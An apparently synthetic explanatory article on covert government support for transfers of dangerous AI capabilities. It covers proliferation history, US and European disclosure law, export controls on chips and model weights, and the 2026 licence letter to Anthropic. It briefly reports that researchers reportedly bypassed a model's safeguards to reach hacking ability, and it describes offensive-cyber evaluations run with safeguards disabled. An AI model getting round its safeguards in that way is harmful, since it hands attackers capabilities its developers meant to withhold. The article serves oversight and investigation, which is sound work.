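# Covert government support for the transfer of dangerous AI capabilities

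## What counts as covert support, and why governments give it

Covert government support for the transfer of dangerous capabilities is help that a state gives a foreign recipient while hiding it from the legislators, auditors and judges who are legally entitled to know. The best-documented cases concern conventional arms, nuclear technology and spyware. Since 2025 similar suspicions have arisen about the specialised chips that artificial intelligence (AI) needs, AI models, and the military and police systems that companies build with those models. The public record on AI is recent and much of it is disputed, so a good part of what is known about how governments give such help, and how investigators prove it, still comes from the older cases.

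A transfer is any act that gives a foreign actor a capability, such as shipping hardware, releasing a model, renting out computing power, supplying a finished system or teaching someone a skill. The recipient may be a government, an armed group or a company, and if it depends on the supplying state's favour, it is that state's client. Support can be as direct as a gift or as slight as telling a customs officer to ignore a shipment. It is covert only if officials conceal it from somebody with a legal right to the information, which is narrower than the everyday meaning. An inquiry must therefore prove that officials supported the transfer and concealed their support, as well as that the transfer took place. A company may have sold the goods without any official's help, or an official may have helped and told everyone with a right to know.

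### Forms of transfer, and which of them a supplier can undo

The most tangible form of support is AI chips, which a client can buy or use remotely by renting computing power (the processing capacity needed to train and run models). A chip in the client's own data centre keeps working even if the supplier later withdraws its support. The supplier can stop repairs, software updates and further shipments, but the damage to the client builds up over years. If the client rents computing power, the data centre's operator can close the account, but the client keeps whatever it has already downloaded, including any model it trained there.

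A developer can give a client access to a model in two ways. It can let the client send requests to a copy on the developer's servers, or it can hand over the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who has them run it without the developer. A government can end remote access abruptly. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how, in June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the American developer Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person anywhere in the world. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone, and businesses and government users in allied countries lost them without warning. By contrast, when the Chinese developer Moonshot AI announced its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, it scheduled the release of the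 full weights for 27 July at the latest. Once people have downloaded the weights, neither Moonshot nor the Chinese government can get the copies back.

Finished systems combine models, software and often hardware for a purpose such as choosing targets, watching a population or breaking into phones. How the vendor built a system determines whether the supplier can withdraw it. A hacking tool that works through the vendor's servers stops when the vendor shuts them down, while a targeting program on the client's own machines keeps running, though without updates it will probably get worse as the enemy adapts.

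The remaining form of support is know-how, which suppliers cannot take back and which leaves the fewest records. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig, in *Importing the Bomb* (2009), stresses the role of tacit knowledge (practical skill gained by doing) in the spread of nuclear weapons. When China gave Pakistan uranium-enrichment technology in the early 1980s, Chinese technicians stayed until the plant was fully running. Iraq tried to develop the technology itself and failed with several enrichment methods between 1981 and 1991 before it settled on another. The AI equivalent would be engineers showing a client's staff how to adapt a model to their own data, or how to keep thousands of chips working together.

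The form of the transfer determines how long others have to stop it. A legislator who learns of improper remote access can still press to have it cut off. If a ministry has secretly helped a client obtain a model's weights, the capability cannot be taken back, and an inquiry can at best hold the people responsible to account and prevent the next case.

### Which capabilities are dangerous enough to matter

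Most AI exports are harmless or nearly so, and an inquiry that covered every translation tool would have too many cases to examine. A workable threshold is whether the transfer lets the client do serious harm that it could not do before, or could do only slowly and at great expense. The obvious candidates are hacking, target selection, mass surveillance and help with biological or chemical weapons, and public measurements exist for hacking.

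The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published a joint test of Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026 (summarised by Woodward and Rogoyski). The evaluators had AI models attack a simulated corporate network. A complete attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about twenty hours. The leading American models reached step 28.5 on average, and the strongest completed the attack in six or seven attempts out of ten. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once in ten attempts.

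The evaluators had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers get less from those models than the figures suggest. Woodward and Rogoyski think the result is evidence only about weakly defended networks. In a separate test of 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never achieved the most severe outcome, running arbitrary code. The best closed models did so for about twenty of the flaws. Still, a model that sometimes completes an intrusion unaided is useful to a client with few skilled hackers, and Kimi K3 is the one of these models whose maker planned to give away copies.

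### What covert support is not

From outside, several other things look much like covert support, and public argument often runs them together with it.

The commonest confusion is with classified programmes that officials have duly reported. In the exchange among political scientists that Goddard (2020) chaired, *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars*, Austin Carson of the University of Chicago gives the example of a secret cyber retaliation that the executive describes to an intelligence committee of Congress behind closed doors. The public knows nothing, yet the executive has followed its reporting duty. What an aide or auditor needs to find out in such a case is who heard what, on which date, and whether the account was true and complete. (What the law obliges officials to report varies with the country and the kind of help.)

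An export licence is a government's permission to send a controlled item or technology to a named foreign recipient. Licensing is confidential because applications contain prices, customers and technical details that would be useful to the applicant's rivals. An unpublished licence is therefore normal, but it begins to look like evidence of covert support if officials refuse to show it to a committee or court with a right to see it, or if they knew that the licence file misdescribed the goods.

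Lax enforcement is harder to distinguish from covert support, because the goods arrive either way. Chips may reach a forbidden user because a handful of inspectors cannot visit every warehouse, or because nobody read the warning. The distinction depends on what officials knew and what they decided, and outsiders rarely have direct evidence of either. A poor inspection record alone would not make a case covert support, but it would count if, after specific and repeated warnings, officials gave an instruction to leave the matter alone and assured the legislature that controls were working.

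An open policy can also have a private motive. Suppose a minister publicly approves a sale of chips without mentioning that the buyer has put money into a relative's firm. The transfer is public, but the minister has hidden a private interest, which is a matter for the law on bribery and conflicts of interest, with its own evidence and remedies. The same affair can include both covert support and a hidden interest. It then helps to plead them separately, since an investigator may be able to prove the payment but not that the help was concealed, or the reverse.

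### Where the help leaves traces

Investigators look for support in three channels. The first is finance, which includes the loans, state guarantees, grants and investments that let a client pay. The second is exports, which includes licences, shipments and any advice officials gave an applicant about what to write in the application. The third is indirect help, such as tolerating the passage of goods through a third country or giving the work to a company or contractor so that no agency's name appears on the papers.

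Investigators cannot rule out government support just because they find no payment. Kroenig notes that nuclear suppliers often provided sensitive material and technology at little or no cost because they wanted the recipient to have it. Between 1958 and 1960, the Soviet Union "loaned" China key components for a uranium-enrichment plant and a plutonium-reprocessing plant.

### Why states help: the nuclear record

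Kroenig (2009) used the nuclear record to test whether governments pass on their most dangerous technology because they need cash. He studied "sensitive nuclear assistance", which the Wilson Center's *Book Discussion*, a notice of a talk he gave, defines as state-sponsored transfer of weapon designs, weapons-grade material or the facilities that make it. His data cover 1951 to 2000, according to IGERT, the American graduate programme that supported his doctoral research. *Exporting the Bomb* reports that the supplier's strategic position was the most important factor and that the data did not support economic explanations, though IGERT describes economics and trade as having a small influence.

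Kroenig (2010), *Exporting the Bomb*, explains the reasoning. The Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, printed it from his talk on the book that grew from the article. In his terms, a state is powerful relative to another if it could invade that state. When the weaker state gets a nuclear weapon, the powerful one can no longer safely intervene, its threats stop being credible, and regional crises may drag it in. It must also put diplomatic and intelligence effort into watching the new arsenal, and its promises of protection matter less to allies that have weapons of their own. A state that could never have invaded has none of these losses, and may even gain if the new weapon constrains a stronger rival.

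Kroenig concludes from this that a state is more likely to help if it is too weak to invade the recipient, shares an enemy with the recipient, and does not rely on a superpower for its own security. The last condition matters because the superpowers opposed the spread of nuclear weapons everywhere and could punish a dependent ally for helping.

Kroenig's leading case is France's aid to Israel. The Suez crisis had shown how little force France could still project in the region. From 1959 to 1965, France built Israel a plutonium-producing reactor and a reprocessing plant at Dimona, gave it a weapon design, trained its scientists and let Israeli observers attend French tests. Israel had assembled a weapon by 1967. China and Pakistan shared an adversary in India, and between 1981 and 1986 China supplied Pakistan with highly enriched uranium, enrichment technology and a weapon design. Between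 1987 and 2002, sensitive technology went from Pakistan to Iran, Libya and North Korea with the help of the scientist A. Q. Khan. Kroenig attributes these transfers to the Pakistani state. Pakistan's government maintained that Khan had acted on his own, and Khan said the same on television in 2004 but later retracted it. The dispute is an early example of a recurring difficulty in this subject, which is showing whether a state backed someone who had access to its resources.

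Soviet help to China fits Kroenig's account less well. The Soviet Union could clearly have sent troops into China, so judging by relative power alone, it should have withheld help. Kroenig's explanation is that the two countries shared an enemy, and that after the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958 Moscow feared an American attack on the Chinese mainland and wanted China to be better able to deter one. That is plausible, but it means that his conditions can lead to opposite predictions, and with so few cases it is hard to say which matters more.

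His figures are some evidence that the help worked. Nine countries acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2000, and three of them (Israel, China and Pakistan) had received sensitive assistance. Egypt asked the Soviet Union and then China for help, but both refused, and it has no nuclear weapons. Another political scientist, Alexander Montgomery, had objected that recipients without long practical experience of a weapons programme would still struggle, whatever they bought. Libya, which had Pakistani help but never produced a bomb, is arguably an example.

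The larger weakness is in what the definitions leave out. Britain is among the six countries counted as having had no sensitive help, although British scientists worked on the Manhattan Project. Because the theory concerns recipients without nuclear weapons, it also omits the covert technical guidance that the United States gave France's existing weapons programme from 1974. That help, which Richard Ullman revealed in *The Covert French Connection* (1989), is among the most interesting cases for a student of covert support because it apparently broke US law until at least 1985. The superpowers' opposition was also less uniform than the theory suggests. In *Austin Carson* (2019), an interview with the website E-International Relations, Carson describes how American leaders kept quiet about Israel's programme because they feared that exposure would provoke other states to follow.

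It is uncertain how far this applies to AI. Nobody has shown that an AI system deters an invasion as a nuclear weapon does, and because private companies make and sell most AI chips, commercial motives may matter more than they did with reactors and enrichment plants. If the core of Kroenig's reasoning holds, though, strong states should be most willing to offer what they can later cut off, such as remote access and rented computing power, and most reluctant to transfer model weights, except perhaps to a partner against a common enemy. An investigator could therefore start by listing the clients that share an adversary with the government in question.

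### Why states hide the help

Wanting to strengthen a friend does not explain why a government would do it secretly, particularly when the adversary finds out anyway. *Secret Wars* (Carson 2018) examines outside powers that secretly joined other people's wars, from the First World War to US-occupied Iraq, and argues that leaders hid their part to keep the war limited. If voters or opposition politicians learn that a foreign power is killing their soldiers, they demand retaliation, and the government may have to comply. Secrecy spares both governments that pressure. The rival's intelligence service usually detects the intervention, and the effort to hide it signals that the intervener wants the fighting to stay within bounds.

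His most striking evidence comes from Korea. According to reviews in Goddard's round table, the Soviet Union secretly sent an estimated 40,000 to 70,000 personnel there to fly planes and operate anti-aircraft guns, and Soviet records credit its crews with shooting down 1,097 enemy aircraft. American intelligence noticed quickly, but Washington said nothing. According to Lawfare, the secret held until the United States declassified a batch of intelligence documents about half a century later.

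Escalation control explains both the outcome and the process in 12 of the 16 interventions in Carson's case studies. It competes with two older explanations, that states hide operations to surprise the enemy and that democratic leaders hide them from a public that would object. Carson does not think he has displaced either one. In a reply to his reviewers, he writes that leaders use secrecy for all sorts of political problems, sometimes for opposite ones in the same week.

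Critics see limits to Carson's theory. John Schuessler suggests that secret wars are just wars that great powers can tolerate losing. Jessica Weeks points out that a democratic leader who hides an intervention risks looking weak while it stays hidden and contemptuous of checks and balances once it leaks, so secrecy is less attractive than Carson implies. The Hudson Institute's reviewer of *Secret Wars* observes that no government intervenes in order to keep a conflict limited; it has a political aim, which is the main influence on what it does. Carson himself restricts the argument to sustained campaigns in limited wars and told E-International Relations that secrecy elsewhere, such as in peacetime covert action, often has other causes. He also concedes that an intervener that trusts its rival to keep quiet runs less risk, and so may intervene more often.

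Fear of escalation gives officials a reason to hide help to a client from newspapers and from hawks in open parliamentary debate. It gives them much less reason to hide it from a few cleared legislators in a closed session, unless they expect a leak. So when a government says it kept silent to avoid a wider war, the first question for an inquiry is whether it briefed those legislators. If it did not, the older explanation, that leaders were evading people who would have said no, becomes the more likely one.

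### What has reached armed groups so far

One might expect covert AI transfers to show up first among proxies, the armed groups that fight with a state's backing. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (August 2026), Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang ask whether smaller wars raise the risk of catastrophe as AI improves. They find that capabilities leave a war zone mainly through people who travel there to learn and through states that deliberately pass capabilities to their proxies. Unlike a downloaded model, both routes pass on experience of what works in combat and how to get round countermeasures.

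Kempkey and colleagues' central finding about armed groups is that these routes have so far carried human skill, not AI. According to press reports they cite, Ukraine sent the Syrian rebel group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham some 20 experienced drone operators and about 150 first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through an on-board camera. The aid played only a modest part, according to the same reports, and the group had been building drones since 2019. Latin American cartel members reportedly joined Ukraine's International Legion to learn drone warfare, but Ukraine was investigating the infiltration, and nobody alleges that it helped them. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 260 in the first half of 2023, but the rise came before the reported infiltration, and Kempkey and colleagues do not attribute it to the training.

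Kempkey and colleagues see more transfer among states. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea trade battlefield lessons and components, and Kempkey and colleagues think it almost certain that wars like the one in Ukraine speed the spread of AI-enabled military technology. Iran uses what it learns from its Shahed drones in Ukraine to improve systems that it later gives to the Houthis in Yemen and Hezbollah in Lebanon. States therefore already pass military technology to proxies regularly, and the open question is when those transfers will include AI. Kempkey and colleagues rate it highly likely that transfers from conflict zones will make terrorist attacks more successful as AI advances, and call an increase in the severity of attacks a realistic possibility. They hold these views with moderate confidence and warn that their ratings cover only the direction of change, not its size.

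Kempkey and colleagues also expect AI to make a great power's involvement in proxy wars cheaper and easier to deny. They partly agree with Carson that deniability can limit escalation. Russia worked through proxies in eastern Ukraine from 2014 to 2022, below the threshold of a great-power clash, and the escalation came when it dropped the pretence and invaded. Iran needed four decades of training, supplies and personal ties to build its network of allied forces. If AI could take over much of the routine communication and logistics, a state without such a history might build a network far faster, though Kempkey and colleagues have low confidence in this and know of no case in which it has happened.

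## What governments must disclose, and to whom

Whether officials concealed a transfer depends on whom the law required them to tell, which varies with the legal form of the help. In the United States, the same AI system could reach the same client as a covert action, an arms sale or a commercial export. Members of Congress should normally hear of a covert action before it begins, and of a large arms sale some weeks before the government approves it. They may never hear of a commercial export unless a committee asks. Britain and the European Union mostly report transfers afterwards, as statistics. An official who expects objections has reason to prefer the form with the lightest disclosure requirements, so an inquiry should ask early who chose the form and when.

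### Covert action by the United States

In American law, a covert action is government activity meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while the government's role stays hidden. Section 3093 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, requires the president to determine, before any agency acts, that the action is necessary to support identifiable foreign policy objectives and important to national security. This determination, called a "finding", must be in writing. If there is no time for that, officials must record the decision as the president makes it and turn the record into a written finding within 48 hours. Apart from this grace period, a finding cannot authorise anything that has already happened, such as a shipment made a month earlier. It also cannot authorise a breach of the Constitution or of any statute.

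Each finding must name every agency that will pay for the action or take a significant part in it. It must also state whether the government expects to use outsiders, such as a foreign state or a private company, to fund the work or carry it out. An investigator can compare those entries with the contracts and travel records of the people who did the work.

The president must normally report the finding in writing to the intelligence committees of both houses before the action starts. In "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests", the president may tell only eight people: the chair and senior minority member of each committee and the party leaders of each house. The president must then give those eight written reasons, and every 180 days must either open the finding to all committee members or give reasons again. Meanwhile, the president must tell the other members that a finding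 exists and give them a general description of it. If the president gives no prior notice, he or she must inform the committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay. The statute sets no deadline for this, so it is the easiest of these rules to stretch.

The president must also keep a record of which members received each finding and when, so an inquiry should not have to rely on memory to establish who knew. Officials must report significant changes to an approved action, which under the U.S. Code include those that involve large new spending, need wider legal authority or pose a serious risk to diplomatic relations. If an agency had a finding for supplying drones to an armed group and then added software that selects targets, it would be hard to argue that the change was not significant. Under the neighbouring section 3094, no federal money may go to a covert action without a finding,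 so a programme that lacks one also involves unlawful spending.

Officials can avoid these duties if the activity falls outside the definition of covert action, which excludes activities whose main purpose is to gather intelligence, traditional diplomatic and military activities, traditional law enforcement, and routine support for any of these or for another agency's open work abroad. If military trainers quietly showed a partner army how to adapt a model to its own drone footage, the Pentagon could call this traditional military activity. No finding would then be necessary, although other rules on reporting to the armed services committees may apply. The statute also qualifies the duty to keep the intelligence committees informed, which agencies must carry out with "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources and methods. An agency's lawyers probably wrote down which exclusion they were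 relying on, and a committee can ask for that memorandum because the duty to produce documents on covert actions expressly includes the legal basis for those actions. The agency may reply that the duty does not apply because there was no covert action.

### Arms sales

The Arms Export Control Act covers weapons and military services that the government sells openly. According to *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026), the executive must notify Congress 30 days before it approves a major sale, or 15 days for NATO members and some other allies. Congress can pass a joint resolution to stop the sale, but the president can veto it. Members have introduced about 300 such resolutions since the 1970s, and none has blocked a sale. The notice still makes the sale public, so reporters and voters can object before it goes through.

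The duty to notify Congress in advance applies only to sales above certain values. At the start of 2025 the usual thresholds were $14 million for major defence equipment and $50 million for other defence articles and services, with higher figures for NATO members and close allies. That April the Trump administration began an effort to have Congress raise them, so an investigator should look up the threshold in force on the date of the sale. Congress learns of smaller sales only from periodic reports, so a seller can avoid advance notice by splitting a package into several small sales. A series of contracts with the same client just under the threshold therefore deserves a closer look.

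According to Khawam, the more useful oversight happens before the formal notice. The State Department shows proposed sales to the relevant committees in confidence, usually for 20 to 40 days. Staff ask for classified briefings on who will use the weapons, and the chair or senior minority member can place a hold, which the department generally respects, but only by custom. In February 2025 the administration formally notified Congress of $8 billion in arms for Israel despite a hold, which Congress had no legal means of enforcing. The act also lets the president skip the waiting period by certifying that an emergency requires the sale. The first Trump administration used this waiver in 2019 for sales to Saudi Arabia, and members of both parties threatened to abolish it.

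This kind of bypass is usually public, and Congress at least knows what it has lost. The bypass is therefore weak evidence of covert support, unless the emergency certificate is inaccurate.

When an intelligence agency itself transfers defence articles or services worth more than $1 million to a recipient outside the agency, the National Security Act generally requires it to report the transfer to the intelligence committees as a significant activity. "Defence articles" here means items on the US Munitions List, the government's list of military goods. A weapon containing AI would probably count, but a rack of commercial AI chips would not.

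### Goods with civil and military uses

Most AI exports are dual-use, meaning they have both civil and military applications. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, licenses them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act does not require BIS to notify Congress before granting a licence, whatever the value or the buyer. A bill called the AI OVERWATCH Act would require such notice for advanced chips.

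Before amending the regulations, the president must send the proposed change, with an explanation, to the Senate's banking committee and the House's foreign affairs committee. The commerce secretary must also send Congress a yearly report under section 4824 of the U.S. Code. It is due by 31 December and covers the previous fiscal year, so Congress might read about a licence granted in October nearly fifteen months later. The report must include enforcement actions, checks on how buyers use the goods and a summary of approved licences for "proscribed persons". The summary can meet this requirement without identifying the deal under inquiry. The report must be unclassified, though it may have a classified annex.

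Section 4820 of the U.S. Code, *Enforcement*, requires Commerce to withhold from the public licence applications, licences, licensing decisions, anything it obtained in connection with them, and evidence from investigations. The secretary may release this material if the secretary decides that doing so is in the national interest. Requesters cannot obtain withheld material through the Freedom of Information Act. The Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, a research group, sued for licensing data covered by the rule's predecessor in the Export Administration Act of 1979. In *WI Proj Nuc Arms v. COMM* (2003), the D.C. Circuit sided with Commerce, even though the 1979 act had by then lapsed and the executive was maintaining its controls under emergency powers.

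Congress has much greater access to this information than the public. The section gives officials no authority to withhold information from Congress or its auditor, the Government Accountability Office, which may pass confidential licence data only to Congress. Commerce must provide licensing information if the chair or the senior minority-party member of a committee with jurisdiction asks for it, so the minority can obtain it without the majority's agreement. Publishing confidential material does require the majority's agreement, because the full committee must first determine that withholding it is contrary to the national interest. Such releases are rare. The House Foreign Affairs Committee announced one, concerning AI chips for China, in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026).

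### Shipments by or for government agencies

Some government exports never produce a licence file. The export regulations contain a licence exception, called GOV, for items that a US department or agency ships itself or receives abroad. On certain conditions, it also covers items that others ship on an agency's behalf. The arms regulations contain a similar exemption. These provisions exist because it would be impractical for the Defense Department to apply to Commerce whenever it sends a laptop to a base in Germany.

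If a shipment falls under an exception, a committee could ask BIS for every relevant licence, receive a complete answer and still not learn of the shipment. The evidence would be in the agency's contract, its written authorisation to the contractor, and the shipping records that exporters must keep. The main thing to check is who ended up with the goods, because an exception for an agency's own use does not allow it to give the equipment to a client. A handover would need a separate legal basis.

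### Britain, the European Union and the Arms Trade Treaty

Section 10 of the Export Control Act 2002 requires the British government to lay a yearly report on export controls before Parliament, but ministers need not give notice before granting a licence. The government also publishes quarterly licensing statistics, which show destinations, types of goods, values and refusals, but normally not the names of the exporter or the buyer. Parliament cannot stop a licence in advance, although a select committee can question ministers about it. The Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members come from both houses, oversees secret operations. With few exceptions, it can examine a particular operation only after it has ended, and only if the prime minister agrees that it is of significant national interest. In the United States, by contrast, the congressional intelligence committees have a right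 to hear about a covert action before it begins.

The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation sets common controls, but each member state grants its own licences and supplies data to the European Commission. The Commission then publishes a yearly report on refusals and on the number and value of licences by type of item and destination. For covert surveillance equipment, the report must separately cover the applications for each kind of item, the state that handled them, the destinations and the decisions. This is more than American law makes public about a comparable sale. But governments may protect commercially sensitive and national security information when they supply the data, and the figures appear well after the licences are granted.

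The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 requires its parties to report by 31 May each year on the previous calendar year's exports and imports of conventional arms. Under Article 13, a state may leave out commercially sensitive or national security information. It does not have to disclose the omission, so a report that leaves out a sale may still comply with the treaty. According to the treaty secretariat, the share of required reports that were filed fell from more than four in five for 2015 to roughly two in three or fewer in the early 2020s, and a growing share of the states that file let only other governments see the report. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it.

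The treaty's eight categories of weapon run from battle tanks to small arms. An armed drone can be reportable as a combat aircraft, but no category covers chips, model weights or a targeting program sold separately. Even a government that reports honestly under the treaty therefore discloses almost nothing about AI transfers.

| Kind of transfer | Who learns of it | When | Whether the public learns |
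|---|---|---|---|
| US covert action | Both intelligence committees, or eight congressional leaders | Before it starts, or later "in a timely fashion" | No |
| US arms sale above the threshold | Congress; committee staff earlier, in confidence | 30 days before approval, 15 for NATO and some allies | Usually, at the formal notice |
| US arms sale below the threshold | Congress, through periodic reports | After approval | In part |
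| US dual-use licence | Any committee with jurisdiction whose chair or senior minority member asks | On request | Only if the full committee or the commerce secretary decides on release |
| Change to US export regulations | One Senate and one House committee | Before the change | Yes, on publication |
| Private letter from BIS requiring a licence | The company | On receipt | Only if the company or officials reveal it |
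| Shipment by or for a US agency under a licence exception | The agency and its contractor | No licensing step | No |
| British export licence | Parliament | Quarterly and yearly, afterwards | Yes, usually without company names |
| EU dual-use licence | The European Parliament and member states | Yearly, afterwards | Yes, as totals |
| Conventional arms under the Arms Trade Treaty | The secretariat and other parties | By 31 May of the next year | Unless the state restricts its report |

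### Where chips, weights and rented computing power fall

The American rules on AI changed on 19 November 2026, when a BIS interim rule took effect. The rules are clearest for advanced chips, which need a licence for China. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as newly covered because of the risk of diversion, in which a licensed item reaches a user or is put to a use that the licence did not allow. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates, except for transactions that involve only preapproved entities. In the other five countries, buyers with American headquarters need no licence, but BIS must receive a monthly report naming the parties, their ultimate parent companies, the product and the quantity. These reports are useful evidence, although they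 fall under the same confidentiality rule as licences.

Export controls on model weights are now weaker than they were on paper in 2025. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule created a licence category for the weights of the most advanced models. Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the November rule deleted the category. A developer that sends weights abroad now needs a licence only if another control applies, such as one on military users or a letter addressed to that developer. The regulations do not cover published software, so a company can put weights on the internet without applying for a licence. A supplier cannot take weights back, and these gaps make transfers of weights among the least likely to leave a licence file.

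For years, BIS advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had urged Congress to give it power over remote access, which suggests it doubted it already had that power. The November rule now requires a licence for chips going to a foreign data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or ultimate parents in Macau, China or another country under a US arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which sums the chips' rated speeds. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), 758 of Nvidia's H200 chips would exceed it, as would 334 of the newer B200. The rule can also require a licence later, if a data centre that already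 has the chips starts to serve such customers.

The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company renting chips in Virginia is not subject to it. BIS also maintains that an October 2023 rule on chips exported "for an entity" with Chinese headquarters already covered some of these rentals, though many companies had assumed it did not. If BIS is right, an inquiry can fairly ask what its officials knew about large rentals between 2023 and 2026, and why they did not act. Otherwise, the rentals were lawful.

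### The letter to Anthropic

BIS can also require one company to get a licence for a specified export without changing any regulation, by sending it an is-informed letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) reports that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly for semiconductor exports to China, that it does not publish them, and that they often come before a public rule. Companies can therefore learn of a restriction before legislators do.

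On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed one addressed to Anthropic. The most detailed account of its terms is Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's note to clients. Anthropic needed a licence to export or re-export its Mythos and Fable models, or to transfer them within a foreign country. This included providing them to any foreign person, even the company's own foreign employees in the United States. The requirement led to the worldwide shutdown mentioned earlier.

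The government did not publish the letter or explain its legal basis. Just Security, writing soon afterwards, had to infer the legal authority and thought it was probably one concerning weapons of mass destruction. Mayer Brown later reported two other grounds. One is section 4817 of Title 50, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence where an item might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown finds some factual basis for the worry about foreign military intelligence, given the models' reported hacking ability, but calls it unprecedented to base a worldwide requirement on a rule about particular countries. The letter also treated access through a company's servers as an export, contrary to the three BIS opinions still on the agency's website.

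The reason for the letter is disputed. According to public reporting, a US company had told senior officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and reach their full hacking ability, including writing working attack code. The Wall Street Journal identified the source of the concern as Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, would not confirm or deny this to the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). Anthropic called the reported weaknesses minor and common to other models. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute, and it did not think this process met that standard.

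On 26 June, two weeks after the first letter, Lutnick sent a second that exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. It did not address exemptions for Fable 5. Anthropic described the approved users as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The restriction ended at least in part around 30 June, after about two and a half weeks of negotiation. S&P Global calls the change a partial reversal, so an investigator should obtain the document that made the change and not assume that every condition lapsed.

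Kessler told the committee that the June restriction had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. The State, Defense and Energy departments take part in reviewing ordinary licence applications, but he said BIS does not "necessarily" follow the same process for an is-informed letter. On the natural reading of the statute, the requirement to give the two committees advance notice did not apply either, because a letter to one company does not amend the regulations. People outside Commerce therefore lost two of their usual chances to object. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration was increasingly making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

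None of this amounts to covert support. The letter restricted access, and Anthropic made it public the same day because customers around the world had lost a service and the company had to explain why. If a letter instead gave a named foreign client access, no one would lose a service, and neither the client nor the supplier would have much reason to mention it. The exemption of 26 June is closer to that case. It allowed named users, including some foreign nationals, to use a powerful hacking tool, and the government did not publish their names.

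Officials who believe a model has a dangerous flaw have a reasonable defence for issuing a directive by private letter, since a published rule would take time and might draw attention to the flaw. Just Security wrote that Commerce might have no option but private directives unless the government was willing to consider broader safety rules for AI. These reasons justify keeping the letter from the public for some weeks, but they are much weaker reasons for withholding it from a committee, which already has a statutory right to confidential licensing information and a duty not to publish it.

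Courts offer a narrower check. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the directive set aside, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's statutory authority. Companies usually challenge federal decisions as arbitrary or badly reasoned under the Administrative Procedure Act, but most of Commerce's work under the Export Control Reform Act is exempt from that law. Plaintiffs therefore have more room to argue that Commerce lacked the authority to act than to challenge how it used that authority.

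A committee looking into access granted this way should therefore ask for every is-informed letter to the developer, every later letter that changed one, the list of exempted partners and the technical assessment behind the decision. The senior minority member can make the request alone. Commerce might object that a letter it wrote itself is not information it "obtained", but that objection looks weak because the confidentiality rule explicitly covers licences and licence decisions. An informal arrangement would be harder to trace. On 26 June another developer said that, at the government's request, it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Such an arrangement may leave only correspondence between the company and the officials who made the request, with no licence or letter.

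## Tracing the money: export credit, third-country funds and state loans

Officials who avoid the licensing system still have to get the client's suppliers paid, and payments leave records at banks, ministries and tax offices. But governments rarely label public funding for a dangerous capability as such. A government can guarantee loans for something harmless, ask a friendly state to pay, or have a state bank lend under a contract that the borrower must keep secret. The best-documented case of the first method is American farm credit for Iraq in the 1980s. Much of that credit passed through the Atlanta branch of Banca Nazionale del Lavoro (BNL), a bank more than 95 per cent owned by the Italian state.

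### How a guarantee on grain can help pay for weapons

An export credit guarantee is a state's promise to repay a lender if a foreign buyer of its exports does not. The US Department of Agriculture offered two kinds through its Commodity Credit Corporation, one for credit of up to three years and one for credit of three to ten years. *Iraq's Participation in U.S. Agricultural Export Programs* (1990), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examines both and describes the steps involved.

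An American exporter agrees to sell wheat to Iraq on credit, and an Iraqi bank promises to pay. For a fee from the exporter, the corporation guarantees 98 per cent of the price and part of the interest. The exporter then sells the guaranteed debt to a bank in the United States, so it is paid as soon as the wheat ships. The Iraqi bank repays the American bank over the following years. If the Iraqi bank defaults, the American bank claims on the guarantee and loses only the uncovered interest and 2 per cent of the principal.

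The government spends nothing beyond administration unless the buyer defaults, so there is no aid budget for Congress to vote on. A lender with 98 per cent cover has little reason to ask whether Iraq can pay.

Guaranteed credit for grain can help a government pay for weapons. Suppose a government has $1 billion in foreign currency for the year, needs $600 million of imported grain and wants $700 million of weapons. If it pays cash for the grain, it has $400 million left and must give up $300 million of the weapons. If it buys $500 million of the grain on guaranteed credit, it pays only $100 million now. It can then buy all the weapons and have $200 million left, while the loan papers accurately list only grain.

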